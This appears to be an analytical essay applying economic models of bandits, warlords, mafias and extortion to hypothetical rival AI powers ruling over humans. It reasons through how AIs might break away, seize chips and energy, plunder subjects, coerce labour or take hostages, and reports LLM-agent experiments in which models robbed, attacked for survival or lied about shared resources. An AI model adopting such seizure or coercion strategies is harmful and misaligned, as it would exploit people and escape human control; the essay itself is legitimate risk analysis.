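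Some resources are worth seizing even if nobody nearby is working. Skaperdas's work on warlords found that income from oil, diamonds and even foreign aid crowds out ordinary production, because people put their effort into fighting over it. In extreme cases, he wrote, this contest can absorb all of an economy's resources. Energy and chips could have a similar effect on AI powers. The more of their income came from such resources, the less they would lose by neglecting the people in their territory.

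AI powers would probably also be much better than medieval lords at finding and taking what people produce. If a person who spent a share *x* of their time on guard could keep only *x*¹⁰ of their output, they would spend ten elevenths of their time guarding or hiding it and end up with about 0.035 units, a seventh of what they had under anarchy. A single ruler with this much power would also be worse off. It would make about 5.5 units from 100 people, compared with 15 when it was no better at taking than a bandit, because its subjects would do so little work. It would gain by limiting its own ability to take, if it could make people believe in the limit. It might also watch people closely enough to force them to work, which the model does not allow for.

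The number of AI powers would depend on how hard it is to become one. Copying an AI takes far less time than raising and equipping an army, so a model that leaked or broke away could quickly become a new contender if it had chips and electricity to run on. If these were easy to get, the AI powers would be like lords with free entry, and would waste almost everything they took. If a few powers held nearly all of them, a newcomer would be like a lord with no warriors, and the existing powers would keep more of the surplus. In the basic model, the number of powers makes no difference to what humans keep. It would matter if more rivals meant more attacks on tax bases, or more land and energy diverted to weapons.

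### Whether armed rivals can go on coexisting

In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, lords divide the land according to the strength of their armies, and nobody is eliminated in battle. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined how long such a situation can last. He defined anarchy as a system in which rivals seize and defend resources with no authority above them. He concluded that it is stable only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and each rival's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

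The first condition matters because powers fund their armies from their territory. Suppose two powers always spend the same share of their resources on fighting, and one starts with twice as much territory as the other, so it can field twice the force. If *m* is 1/2, it will hold only about 1.4 times as much territory as the other after the next round, and the gap will continue to close. If *m* is 1, the ratio stays at two to one. If *m* is 1.5, the ratio grows to 2.8 in the next round and 4.8 in the one after, and before long the weaker power has almost nothing. Konrad and Skaperdas assume that *m* is never above 1, so this does not happen to the lords in their model.

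It is hard to guess how decisive force would be between AI powers. If many copies of an AI had the same security flaw, a rival that found it might disable them all at once. Backups scattered across many sites would make such a victory much harder.

Hirshleifer's second condition becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. In the contest for a prize of 100, each rival has 25 left after spending on its forces when there are two rivals, but only 1 when there are ten. A rival that needs 5 units to maintain itself would therefore survive with one opponent but not with nine. An AI power also has such a minimum, since it must at least replace worn-out chips and pay for electricity.

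Patience can also make the rivalry more violent. In Thompson's model, a patient AI spares its subjects because it values their future output. But Skaperdas points out that a ruler who wins territory today will have more revenue for later wars, and may be rid of his rival for good. The more he cares about the future, the more victory is worth to him and the harder he will fight. A patient AI could therefore be careful with its own subjects while being reckless towards its rivals, whose subjects would be caught up in the fighting.

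### Language models in worlds without a state

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) placed nine agents run by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in a simulated world with no government. Each agent started with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. It could farm, trade, give food or land away, or rob another agent. The victim could resist or submit. If it submitted, the robber became its superior and was supposed to protect it from others.

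In each of four runs with the standard settings, all the agents ended up under a single ruler. Across 85 runs, including many with altered settings, robberies fell from 39% of all actions to 4% once all the agents had the same ruler. Farming rose from 48% to 74%, and trade from 13% to 23%. Agents that could remember only one day took more than 90 days on average to come under one ruler, compared with 21 days in one of the standard runs. Dai and colleagues think that agents with longer memories learn sooner that submitting benefits them.

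The rules made a single ruler likely from the start. An agent could never withdraw its submission, and when its superior submitted to someone else, it came under the new ruler too, so groups could merge but never split. Subordinates also could not resist a robbery by their superior, which helps explain why resisted robberies almost disappeared. The results show how often agents robbed each other, but not how much food subordinates could keep.

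More recent experiments are just as far from a world of competing rulers. A simulation described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two agents together as their energy ran out. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the instructions called the situation a game. Agents run by the five other models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents shared energy in most trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests each was based on only six trials. It is hard to draw general conclusions about AIs under anarchy when the choice of model and a few words in the instructions make this much difference.

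*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) came closer to testing Olson's theory by examining whether a language model with power over others would preserve the resource it depended on. Four agents shared a $120 pool, and after each round the money left in it doubled, up to a maximum of $120. In one version, three of the agents were "peasants" who could each take up to $30 a round, and the fourth was a "king" who moved last and could take everything that remained. An agent scored a third of a point for each dollar it took and a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. If the peasants took nothing, a king who emptied a full pool would score 40 points once, while one who left it alone would score 30 points a round for up to twelve rounds.

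Most kings destroyed the pool anyway. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds was 73% lower with a king than among equals, and 87% lower when the king could also lie about the pool's size. With GPT-5 as both king and peasants, the pool collapsed in all five runs, after about four rounds on average. The models seemed to understand the problem. When Borah asked six of them to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that would yield more over several rounds, they chose the sustainable strategy at least 92% of the time.

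These kings had no rivals, so competition cannot explain why they took so much. The theories of Olson, Thompson, and Konrad and Skaperdas all assume rulers who act in their own long-term interest, but most of the models in this experiment did not. With GPT-4o, however, the pool survived every run in which the king could not lie about the pool's size. In the surviving runs that Borah examined closely, one with GPT-4o and one with OpenAI's o3, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, when it had no future income to protect.

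## Bidding for human cooperation, and protection rackets

A person choosing between two rulers has to weigh how much each one takes and how dangerous it is to live under each. Suppose someone owns property worth 10 units. Two AI powers, A and B, each take 4 units a year, and under either there is a 20% chance each year of losing the property to an attack. Under either power, this person can expect to lose 6 units a year, 4 to the ruler and 2 to attacks. If moving is free, A can attract people from B by taking less, protecting them better, or making B's territory more dangerous.

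| What A does | Yearly cost of living under A | Yearly cost of living under B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Cuts its take from 4 to 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Protects better, cutting the risk to 10% | 5 | 6 |
| Raids B's territory, raising the risk there to 30% | 6 | 7 |

A can get 1 unit ahead of B by lowering its take, improving its protection or raiding. If B matches a lower take or better protection, everyone's cost falls to 5, but if B answers raids with raids, everyone's cost rises to 7 and nobody has a reason to move.

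In the price competition described earlier, rivals could compete only by lowering their take. They might prefer to threaten each other's subjects if that is cheaper. With 100 subjects, cutting the take by 1 unit per subject costs A 100 units a year, while a few raids that sway B's subjects just as much through fear might cost 20. But raids also destroy property A hoped to tax and invite retaliation.

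### Telling protection from a racket

Tilly considered someone a legitimate protector if he shields people from a real danger that he has little control over, especially if he charges no more than his competitors. A racketeer charges for protection from a danger that he created or that doesn't exist. Tilly thought many governments were racketeers by this standard, because they had provoked or invented threats of war and were often the largest current threat to their own citizens' livelihoods.

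Even a legitimate protector can overcharge. Lane distinguishes the cost of protection from tribute, which is whatever a prince collects beyond that cost, whether or not the danger is real. Overcharging is a separate problem from racketeering, because a ruler could create a danger and sell protection from it at cost, which would be a racket without any tribute.

To separate plunder from payment for protection, Lane (1958), in *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, preferred to use "plunder" only when a ruler takes so much that people cannot keep paying and still maintain their production. He saw little use in applying the word to everything a government collects by threatening force, since even governments that provide good service collect money this way. By Lane's definition, the patient AI in Thompson's model never plunders anyone, however little it leaves them.

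It can be hard to tell how much of a ruler's spending is necessary. Lane expected that if the managers of a government also owned it, they would pay themselves high wages, which would count as costs rather than tribute. An AI power could likewise describe new data centres as defence spending when it wanted them for something else.

Some subjects profit from their ruler's strength. A merchant who pays his prince 10 for safe access to foreign markets has an advantage of 5 over competitors who pay their princes 15. Lane called this advantage a protection rent. A prince could create one by attacking the competitors, so his merchants might support a policy that makes trade more dangerous for everyone else.

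### A racket that nobody planned

Rival AI powers could put their subjects in the position of a racketeer's victims without agreeing to do so. Suppose someone has 10 units to lose and faces a 0.1 risk of losing them, with or without protection. Protection is then worth nothing to them. If a rival's hostility raises the risk to 0.5 for people without protection but leaves it at 0.1 for people with it, the expected loss is 5 units without protection and 1 with it, so this person will pay up to 4 units for protection.

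Suppose providing this protection costs an AI power 1 unit per person.

| Situation | Payment | Expected loss | Total cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostility | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hostility, no protection | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Hostility, protection at the highest price | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Hostility, protection at cost | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If A and B each endanger the other's subjects, both can charge up to 4, of which 3 is tribute. Competition between them might remove the tribute by bringing the price down to 1, but the danger would remain, so their subjects would still be worse off than if neither power had been hostile.

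Judged separately, both powers pass Tilly's test. B protects its subjects from a real danger from A, and A can say the same about B. Together they create the danger that both are paid to reduce. A might have attacked only because it wanted B's land, not to help B collect more from its subjects.

A selfish AI would not spend resources on hostility just to raise a rival's income, but once both AIs are collecting protection payments, neither may want peace. If each has 100 subjects and charges them the full 4 units a year, each makes 300 a year after paying for protection. As long as the hostilities cost each AI less than that, both do better than they would in peace, when their subjects would have no reason to pay. Peace would save each group of subjects 400 units a year, but they have no say.

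This argument holds only if subjects can refuse to pay when they see no danger. A ruler that can take the same 4 units by force doesn't need a threat from its rival. Lane thought subjects often had some choice, even if a poor one. Peasants in Roman Egypt fled into the desert, and serfs ran away to towns where they could hide for a year and a day. Because of smuggling, a king might have to charge a lower salt tax near the border than in the middle of his kingdom. An AI power that left humans few escapes like these could tax them without needing a rival to threaten them.

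### Protection that sends thieves next door

Even protection from a real, outside danger can leave people worse off. Bandiera (2002) examines this problem in nineteenth-century Sicily in *Land Reform, the Market for Protection*. Feudalism formally ended there in 1812, and one historian estimates that the number of large landowners rose from 2,000 to 20,000 by 1860. The barons had kept private armies, but many of the new owners lived in distant cities, and the island usually had fewer than 350 policemen. Cattle thieves were common, so landowners hired armed men, and Bandiera traces the origins of the mafia to this trade in protection.

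A guarded farm encourages thieves to rob the one next door. Suppose a thief will steal 10 units from one of two farms. He robs the unguarded farm if only one has guards, and otherwise chooses at random. With no guards, each owner expects to lose 5. If guards cost 4 and only one owner hires them, he pays 4 and his neighbour loses 10. Each owner is better off hiring guards whatever the other does. But when both hire them, each pays 4 and still expects to lose 5 to the thief.

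Bandiera's model is more detailed but has the same trap. It also predicts that the mafia earns more when the same land has more owners, because each owner will pay to be among the few who are protected. In the model, the mafia does best by offering less than full protection, even when protection is cheap to provide, so some theft continues.

To test this, Bandiera used an 1881 parliamentary survey covering 70 Sicilian towns. The mafia was more likely to be active where land was more divided, as the model predicts, though Bandiera acknowledged that the data did not allow a rigorous test. Other economists explain the mafia's location differently. Dimico, Isopi and Olsson, in *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, linked its presence to orange and lemon growing. Buonanno, Durante and colleagues (2011) linked it to sulphur, then Sicily's most valuable export, and found no clear role for the other proposed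 causes. Across these studies, the evidence that valuable property attracted the mafia is more consistent than the evidence on the effect of dividing land, and a survey of towns cannot show whether guards sent thieves to neighbouring farms.

The same problem could arise for humans who buy protection from AI powers. If one city paid an AI power to block a rival's cyberattacks, the rival might attack the next city instead, which would then have to pay for protection too. The rival would probably move on if it were looking for easy theft, but not if it wanted a particular power station.

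Sicily also shows that a protector can pass Tilly's test at first and fail it later. Landowners originally wanted protection from bandits, but according to an 1876 parliamentary report, they came to prefer the most violent bandits as guards. The mafia gained power and a reputation for violence from this work and used both to extort money.

### Several collectors on one road

Rivals have little reason to charge less if people must pay all of them. Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, studied such a case in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where a peace agreement had just ended a 30-year civil war. Between November 2005 and July 2006, they sent local surveyors to ride along with truck drivers on 304 trips. The surveyors recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station staff. Drivers paid about $40 a trip, or 13% of the trip's total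 cost.

At most checkpoint payments, the driver handed over a dollar or less, or a packet or two of cigarettes, and drove on. Drivers paid money at checkpoints 5,387 times, and the officer mentioned a specific violation only 21 of those times.

Under the peace agreement, the government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh, but none from the neighbouring province of North Sumatra. On the road from Meulaboh to Medan, which crosses both provinces, the average number of checkpoints in Aceh fell from about 30 to between two and three. Olken and Barron could therefore see whether officers in North Sumatra raised their prices when drivers had fewer people to pay in Aceh.

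For every 10% fall in the expected number of checkpoints on the whole route, the average payment at a North Sumatran checkpoint rose by about 5% to 8%. If officers had charged a fixed amount regardless of what others took, their prices would not have changed. If one boss had set every price, the remaining checkpoints would have made up the whole loss. Officers who set prices independently should raise them, but not enough to make up the whole loss, because each ignores how his price reduces the others' income. Most of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out a single boss, but a separate comparison of districts within Aceh suggested that officers set prices independently.

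The price rises cancelled part of the benefit to drivers. Olken and Barron estimate that an 80% cut in checkpoints reduced total checkpoint payments by only 51%. The earlier case of several AI powers taxing the same people is similar, and could arise if one controlled electricity, another communications and a third transport. A person who needed all three services would have to pay all three powers, and rivalry would lower the total only if each service had more than one seller.

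On the Meulaboh road, payments to officers rose by about 16% from the start of a trip to the end. A driver near his destination has fewer bribes left to pay, so he gains more by finishing the trip. The other road in the study showed no clear pattern, perhaps because it passed through several cities where a driver might stop. Officers with a visible gun collected about 17% more than those without one.

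Many drivers also paid police or soldiers for a place in an armed convoy. These fees averaged about $14 a trip, as much as all the checkpoint payments together. The convoys were supposed to protect trucks from separatist rebels, but the rebels were no longer active when the survey began. By Tilly's test, charging for protection from a danger that had passed looks like a racket, unless the fee also got drivers easier treatment from the police.

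Unlike AI powers, the officers had superiors and could get into trouble. Olken and Barron announced early results at a press conference in April 2006, and about two weeks later the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter. Newspapers reported a police raid on an illegal checkpoint around then. Such publicity would help humans under AI powers only if it mattered to somebody who could stop the AIs from collecting.

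### When a stronger rival brings better service

In Medellín, Colombia, pressure from a stronger rival seems to have led gangs to do more for residents. The city has about 350 small gangs, known as combos, with at least one in almost every poor or middle-income neighbourhood. Their main business is selling drugs, but many also stop fights, deter thieves, settle disputes and collect debts, often for a fee.

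For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. They asked how often the gang and the state stepped in to deal with 17 common problems, such as robberies and unpaid debts. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), the state averaged 0.41 and the gangs about 0.33. In 31% of neighbourhoods, residents rated the gang as more responsive than the state.

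The usual theory is that gangs fill a gap left by a weak state. To test this, Blattman and colleagues used a change in Medellín's internal borders. In 1987 the city replaced six administrative areas with sixteen, each served by its own police station and city offices for settling disputes. Some blocks ended up farther from these services than similar blocks across the new border. Over the following decades, the city greatly increased its spending on security, so the closer blocks had more of a state presence.

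Gangs governed more where the state was closer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they simply filled gaps left by the state. Being 400 metres closer, the typical difference between paired blocks, raised the measure of gang governance by about 23%. State governance rose by about 11%, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The gangs' response was strongest near places suited to profitable drug sales and almost absent far from them.

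Gang leaders said that keeping order protected their drug business. A quiet neighbourhood gives police less reason to visit, and the leaders also believed that satisfied residents were less likely to inform on them. The survey offers little support for the belief that order won residents' loyalty. Residents of blocks closer to the state did not trust the gangs more on average, and those near drug markets trusted both the gangs and the state less.

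Blattman and colleagues describe the choice with a model in which a gang earns money from both protection and drugs. More state services reduce demand for the gang's services, which encourages it to do less. But more police also put its drug income at risk, and governing helps to protect that income. In the usual case, the gang governs more in response to a stronger state if

*λπ* > *γ*

Here *π* is what the gang could earn from fully controlling the block, mostly through drugs. Extra governing by the gang protects this income, and *λ* is how much an increase in state presence adds to that protection. *γ* is how strongly the state's services reduce what people will pay the gang for its own. If *γ* is 1 and *λ* is 0.2, a stronger state leads the gang to govern more only where *π* is above 5. In a simple version of the model, *λ* is positive only while the gang governs more than the state does.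 Once the state governs much more than the gang, extra effort by the gang achieves less, which may be why gangs rarely govern Medellín's rich neighbourhoods.

An AI power might respond in the same way if people could help a rival find something the AI wanted to protect. Suppose it kept backup computers in a town and feared that residents would reveal where they were. It would have a reason to keep the residents content, and more reason if the rival were more dangerous. If nothing residents knew or did could affect the AI's safety, the Medellín result would give them little reason to expect better treatment.

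The gangs also held back from people who could cause them trouble. A gang member told the researchers that they avoided charging grocers who seemed likely to report them. Bus lines and delivery drivers from outside the neighbourhood paid heavily and usually got no service in return. Residents and businesses that paid weekly fees typically paid $1 or $2. These fees bought some protection from thieves, but they were also partly a way to avoid harm from the gangs, since about half of those surveyed expected threats or violence against anyone who refused to pay.

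Blattman and colleagues could not check whether the paired blocks in the border study started out the same, because nobody had recorded gang activity block by block before 1987. Many pairs also lay inside one gang's territory, so comparing them shows where that gang concentrated its efforts. In a separate experiment, the city sent more civilian staff to selected neighbourhoods for two years and saw no average change in gang governance. Any response may take longer, or depend on police being able to arrest gang members and seize their drugs.

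### Bidding for human help

AI powers might also compete directly for human help. They could want labour, legal title to land or companies, or consent that makes their control easier for others to accept. Rivalry would affect the price of each differently, as long as humans had it to sell.

Workers benefit most clearly from competition between AI powers. Suppose an engineer's work is worth 6 units a year to either of two powers, and she would accept any job that pays more than 1. A single employer could offer her just over 1. With two employers, an offer of 5 from one gives the other a reason to offer 5.5, and the bidding can continue until she receives close to 6. Her wage rises this way only while engineers are scarce. If there are 100 of them and the two powers need only 80 between them, the other 20 will accept just over 1, and wages will fall for everyone.

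When human help decides which AI wins a contest, most people may still get nothing for it. For example, a dam might have 101 owners, a majority of whom can transfer control to either of two AI powers. Control is worth 100 to each power. If 50 owners are firmly committed to each side, the one undecided owner can demand almost 100 for their vote, while the committed owners have nothing to bargain with.

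The money would spread further if all the owners were open to offers. If A paid 1 unit each to 51 of them, B could win by offering 2 units to one of those and a small sum to each of the 50 A left out. A would have to pay more people, or pay each of them more, to be safe from a counteroffer. Humans with no fixed loyalty to any AI power would therefore be better off as a group, as long as the powers were still trying to outbid each other.

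Without a rival bidder, owners might sell their consent for much less than it costs them. Suppose A is the only buyer, and its control of the dam would cost every owner 10 units through higher electricity prices. An owner who expects A to get 51 signatures without hers expects to lose 10 whether or not she signs, so she may sign for 1. If 51 owners reason this way, A pays 51 units and the owners lose 1,010 between them. Much like the Sicilian landowners, each makes a sensible choice that contributes to a result all of them would have paid to avoid. A rival bidder would raise the price of a signature, but that might not help the owners much if the rival's control of the dam would cost them just as much.

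Promises made during a contest may also lapse when it ends. An AI power has a reason to keep paying someone whose work it needs every day, but it needs a signature only once. Suppose it promises an owner 5 units at the start of each year for life in return for her vote, but stops paying once its control of the dam is secure. If the contest has a one in four chance of ending each year, she will receive four payments on average, or 20 units in total. Payment in advance would be safer only if the winner could not take it back.

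European kings faced similar choices with the powerful lords whose private armies they needed in war. As Tilly describes, these lords were also potential rivals, so kings bought their support with tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the royal treasury. As rulers grew stronger, they took away the lords' means of fighting. The Tudors broke up private armies and demolished fortresses in England, and Louis XIII destroyed the castles of rebel lords in France. The English crown had more trouble disarming the Percy and Dacre families because their armies, though a threat, also helped hold off the Scots, but both families eventually submitted.

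Rulers did not always keep their promises to the people who financed their wars. In 1522 Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5% interest to fight the emperor Charles V. This began a long series of royal bonds backed by revenue from the city. The crown later defaulted on them, and Tilly thinks this helped turn wealthy Parisians against it during the Fronde, a series of revolts in the mid-seventeenth century. A king who broke his word risked rebellion as well as the loss of future loans. An AI power would not have to fear rebellion, so it would have reason to repay its human supporters only while it expected to need more help from them.

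## How the risk of being displaced affects a ruler's restraint

A ruler that spares its subjects gives up something now to collect more later, so restraint is worthwhile only if the ruler expects to still be in power. Thompson's condition for restraint, *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, leaves out the chance that a rival will drive the ruler out. The AIs in his model can lose subjects who flee, but not territory.

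Let *h* now stand for displacement risk, the chance in each period that a ruler loses its subjects to a rival for good. The ruler collects next period's take only if it survives, which has a chance of 1 − *h*. The same applies to the smaller income it would get after stealing everything. Income next period is therefore worth only *δ*(1 − *h*) times as much as income now, and the condition becomes

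*δ*(1 − *h*)(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose, as before, that stealing everything yields 10 units once and 2 in each later period. The ruler is patient, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Ruler's take per period (*T*) | Left to subjects | Highest displacement risk at which the ruler holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 74% |
| 6 | 4 | 47% |
| 4 | 6 | 21% |
| 3 | 7 | 8% |

Rivalry most easily ends restraint in the rulers that take least. A ruler that takes 6 will keep holding back even if it has a nearly 50% chance of losing its subjects each year. One that takes 3 will steal everything once that chance passes about 8%, when it could still expect to last about twelve years. The ruler that takes less has more to gain from theft, because it has left its subjects more to steal, and less to lose, because its regular income is smaller.

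This is a problem for the hope that several AIs would protect humans. Theft becomes much more tempting when rulers compete both for subjects, which lowers what they take, and for territory, which raises their risk of being displaced. In the earlier price example with free movement, two AI powers undercut each other until what they took only just covered the cost of protection. A ruler in that position earns nothing by holding back, so it would gain by robbing everyone at once, however patient and secure it was.

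Easier escape slightly raises the risk of displacement at which a ruler stops holding back. If people who fled could take everything with them (*s* = 0), a ruler taking 3 would hold back until the risk reached about 26%.

Restraint could also wear away gradually. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which a village's wealth grows each year and a bandit decides how much of it to take. The more likely he is to lose the village, the more he takes now. Suppose, for example, that doubling its take is always worth the same to a ruler, whatever the take was before. The ruler then does best by taking a share 1 − *δ*(1 − *h*) of its subjects' wealth each year, where *δ* is its discount factor and *h* is its yearly risk of being displaced. With a discount factor of 0.95, that share is 5% if the ruler is secure, 24% if the risk is 20%, and 100% if the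 ruler is certain to be displaced.

### Whether AIs would be patient

Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they can back themselves up and do not age. But while a backup could preserve a defeated AI's memories and aims, it could not preserve the AI's hold on the people it had been taxing. Even a perfectly patient AI (one with a discount factor of 1) that had been leaving people 7 units would rob them once its risk of being displaced passed 12.5%.

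A long life does not necessarily make an AI patient either. How much an AI values the future depends on its aims, and one that could run for a thousand years might care only about finishing its current task.

An AI power could lose its subjects through conquest, but a newer model built by a rival might also replace it. If a system capable of taking over appeared every two years and had an even chance of succeeding, the displacement risk would be about 29% a year. At that risk, only the rulers in the table that take 6 or 8 would still hold back. An AI that built its own successor would have less to fear if the successor kept the same aims and went on collecting for them. It might still hurry to collect if it doubted that it could pass those aims on.

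In an arms race, even an AI with no risk of being displaced has a reason to seize resources early if it can use them to produce more. Suppose an AI can turn what it takes into chips and power stations that double its resources every year. One unit today is then worth two units next year, so even a perfectly patient AI, with a discount factor of 1, behaves as if the factor were 0.5. It would rob its subjects unless its regular take was at least 6. If its resources grew by 20% a year instead, it would hold back at a take of 4 but not at 3.

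The pressure would disappear if human output grew just as fast. It would also ease once a lack of energy or land slowed growth, though by then the AI might already have taken what people had.

### Spending on subjects in order to survive

A threatened ruler has to pay for its defence, and its subjects may be its main source of income, which could give it a reason to treat them better. Suppose a ruler takes 6 units a period and faces a 50% risk of displacement each period, so it would rather steal everything. If spending 1 unit a period on defence cuts that risk to 20%, the ruler keeps only 5 units a period but can expect to collect them for longer. Holding back is then worth about 21 units in total, compared with about 12 for stealing everything, so the ruler spares its subjects.

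This depends on the defences working. If the rival also spends more, the risk may return to 50%, leaving the ruler with a smaller net income and even more reason to steal. Konrad and Skaperdas described this kind of dissipation, but here the subjects bear part of the loss.

Threatened rulers also have less reason to pay for improvements that take years to repay their cost. Suppose a school costs the ruler 1 unit now and raises its income by 0.3 units in every later year. That extra income is worth 5.7 units to a secure ruler with a discount factor of 0.95. If the ruler also faces a 20% risk of displacement each year, the income is worth 0.95 units, slightly less than the school costs. The ruler would then build the school only if educated subjects would soon make the ruler harder to defeat. A ruler likely to be attacked next spring would gain more by seizing grain to feed its soldiers.

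A ruler that is certain to lose has a further reason to strip or burn what it cannot carry away, because anything it leaves behind becomes the tax base of a rival it may have to fight again.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have taxed some villages and raided others. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) examined when these groups settle. Ten surveyors reconstructed the yearly history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites from residents' memories, and he compared how armed groups responded to changes in the world prices of gold and coltan, an ore used in electronics.

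Coltan is easy to tax because it is bulky. A miner typically produces about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks along roads that a few armed men can block. A gold miner produces at most a few grams and can hide them. In 2000, demand linked to the PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Armed groups settled at coltan mines, taxed the output and offered protection. When gold prices rose sharply after 2006, groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings. There they sold work permits and taxed households and market traders.

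These findings fit Olson's theory that a ruler stays where it can collect taxes. They also show that a valuable tax base attracts rivals, since the share of coltan areas that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000. An AI power with very productive subjects would likewise have more reason both to spare them and to fear losing them to a rival.

Some groups became elaborate governments. In 2017, one called the NDC-R taxed about 38,000 adults in 108 villages, ran a census and courts, and had its own anthem. Sánchez de la Sierra reports that it set its 10% tax on business turnover to compete with the government's rate, and this kind of rivalry could benefit subjects.

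Henn and colleagues used the same survey to study what happened when a group lost its territory. The FDLR, a Rwandan armed group descended from forces that carried out the 1994 genocide, had a reputation as one of the most brutal in the region. Yet by 2009 it controlled almost all of Basile, a chiefdom of about 3,100 square kilometres, and rarely attacked the villages it taxed there. In 2007 and 2008 it collected about $500 a year per village in poll taxes, compared with about $83 from pillage.

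In March 2009, 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 United Nations troops began an operation against the FDLR, an armed group with about 6,000 fighters. The group had taxed every surveyed village in its territory in 2008, but by 2011 it taxed only about a tenth of them. Its fighters retreated to a nearby forest and began raiding the villages they used to tax, usually at night and for less than an hour. Before the operation, the FDLR had pillaged 9% of these villages in an average year. Afterwards, that share rose by 23 percentage points more than in other villages.

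Henn and colleagues looked for other explanations, but residents reported few attacks meant as punishment, raids by other armed groups did not increase, and the FDLR did not start pillaging more in villages it held elsewhere. Former members of armed groups also described this behaviour in interviews. One said that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it," and that fighters who expect to lose a village steal as much as they can.

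However, the operation both ended the FDLR's hopes of keeping the villages and stopped the group from collecting taxes there. Fighters hiding in a forest need food whatever they expect to happen later. A group that still taxed a village but expected to lose it would provide a cleaner test. The main comparison also rests on fewer than twenty villages, nearly all in one chiefdom.

The timing of the raids suggests that people in a multipolar AI world could be in most danger on a contested border between two AI powers, where neither is secure enough to have much stake in them. The Congolese army was strong enough to stop the FDLR from taxing villages but too weak to keep it out. About two thirds of the raids hit villages under army control, and in half of those cases no soldiers were there at the time.

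A settlement might avoid some of this harm. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, the published version of the research by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, found no such rise in plunder when the state negotiated with rebels instead of attacking them. But negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form. If AI powers paid displaced rivals to leave humans alone, they might encourage new rivals to appear and demand payment.

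### Payment in advance

Thompson also considers an AI with only one chance to take anything from humans, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims on the same people. Such an AI has no future income to protect, so it will steal any surplus it finds. In his model, based on the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, humans protect themselves by producing no surplus.

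Suppose that when humans produce plenty of zinc, the AI gets 10 by stealing it, 5 by buying it and 4 by ignoring humans and doing something else. If humans produce only enough for their own needs, stealing yields just 2, so the AI would rather ignore them. But it could do better by paying for zinc in advance and collecting it later. This is worth 5*β*, where *β* is how much the AI values zinc delivered later compared with zinc now. The AI will pay if *β* is at least 0.8. In general, it pays if *β* ≥ *I*/*E*, where *E* is its gain from trade and *I* is what it gets by ignoring humans.

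Part of the appeal is that humans don't have to organise a strike. Each person has their own reason not to produce a surplus until the AI pays, because they will lose any surplus they produce.

However, an AI with a weak claim might pay for zinc that another AI steals before delivery. If *β* is 0.95, the AI in the example will stop paying in advance once the chance of theft passes about 16%. That chance could be high when many AIs make claims on the same people, which is the situation Thompson uses to introduce the case.

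The AI also has to trust humans to deliver the zinc it has paid for. Thompson concludes that they always will, since the AI would otherwise seize what little they have. But his payoffs leave out the work humans would save by breaking their promise. If making the zinc takes effort worth 3 units to them and the AI could seize only 1 unit in retaliation, they would do better to keep the payment and produce nothing. The AI would foresee this and refuse to pay.

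Forced labour is a more serious problem. Thompson notes that an AI cannot steal zinc that does not yet exist, but it may be able to make people produce it. Suppose forced workers would produce zinc worth 7 units to the AI. If guarding them costs 3, the AI gains 4, which is less than the 4.75 it would get by paying in advance with a *β* of 0.95. If better surveillance cuts the guarding cost to 1, the AI gains 6 and will use force.

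Even groups that cannot stay long use forced labour. Henn and colleagues found that the FDLR made villagers work in 78% of its attacks in Basile, mostly to carry away stolen goods. Carrying goods is easy to supervise, but an engineer who is forced to work can do a poor job without anyone noticing. People whose work an AI could not easily check would therefore have a better chance of being paid.

An AI could also take hostages. Suppose it controls a city's water supply and threatens to cut off the water unless the residents make zinc. If they would lose 20 units without water and 3 by doing the work, they will do the work as long as they believe the threat. They might doubt it, since an AI with only one chance to take anything gains nothing by carrying out the threat after they refuse. But an AI that dealt with many cities could cut off one to frighten the others, and an AI that could bind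 itself in advance to carry out the threat could make it credible even with only one city.

Finally, the AI could seize the mine, the smelter and the power station, which exist even if people refuse to refine zinc. If it could run them with its own machines and gain 6 units, it would have no reason to pay people for zinc worth 5. Withholding work protects people only if the AI can neither force them to do the work nor do it more cheaply itself.

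### When a ruler is better than none

*Organizing Violence* (Bates, Greif and Singh 2002) also models people who stay poor to avoid robbery. In the model, two groups without a ruler divide their time between work, military training and leisure, and can raid each other. If neither group trains fighters, each has to produce so little that the other isn't tempted to attack. If both train fighters, they can safely produce more, but training takes time away from work and leisure.

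A ruler who specialises in violence can offer both groups a better arrangement, in which they disarm and pay taxes and the ruler attacks only those who raid or refuse to pay. If the ruler robs people who have paid, both groups stop paying and rearm. The ruler then becomes a warlord, living off whatever it can seize from a poorer and better-armed population.

This arrangement needs a minimum tax, because the ruler must earn enough to prefer it to plunder. Suppose each group produces 10 units, a raid costs the ruler 1 unit and succeeds 80% of the time, and a warlord can make 1 unit a period. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no risk of displacement, the tax must be at least 9%. If the risk of displacement is 44%, the minimum rises to about 28%, roughly three times as much.

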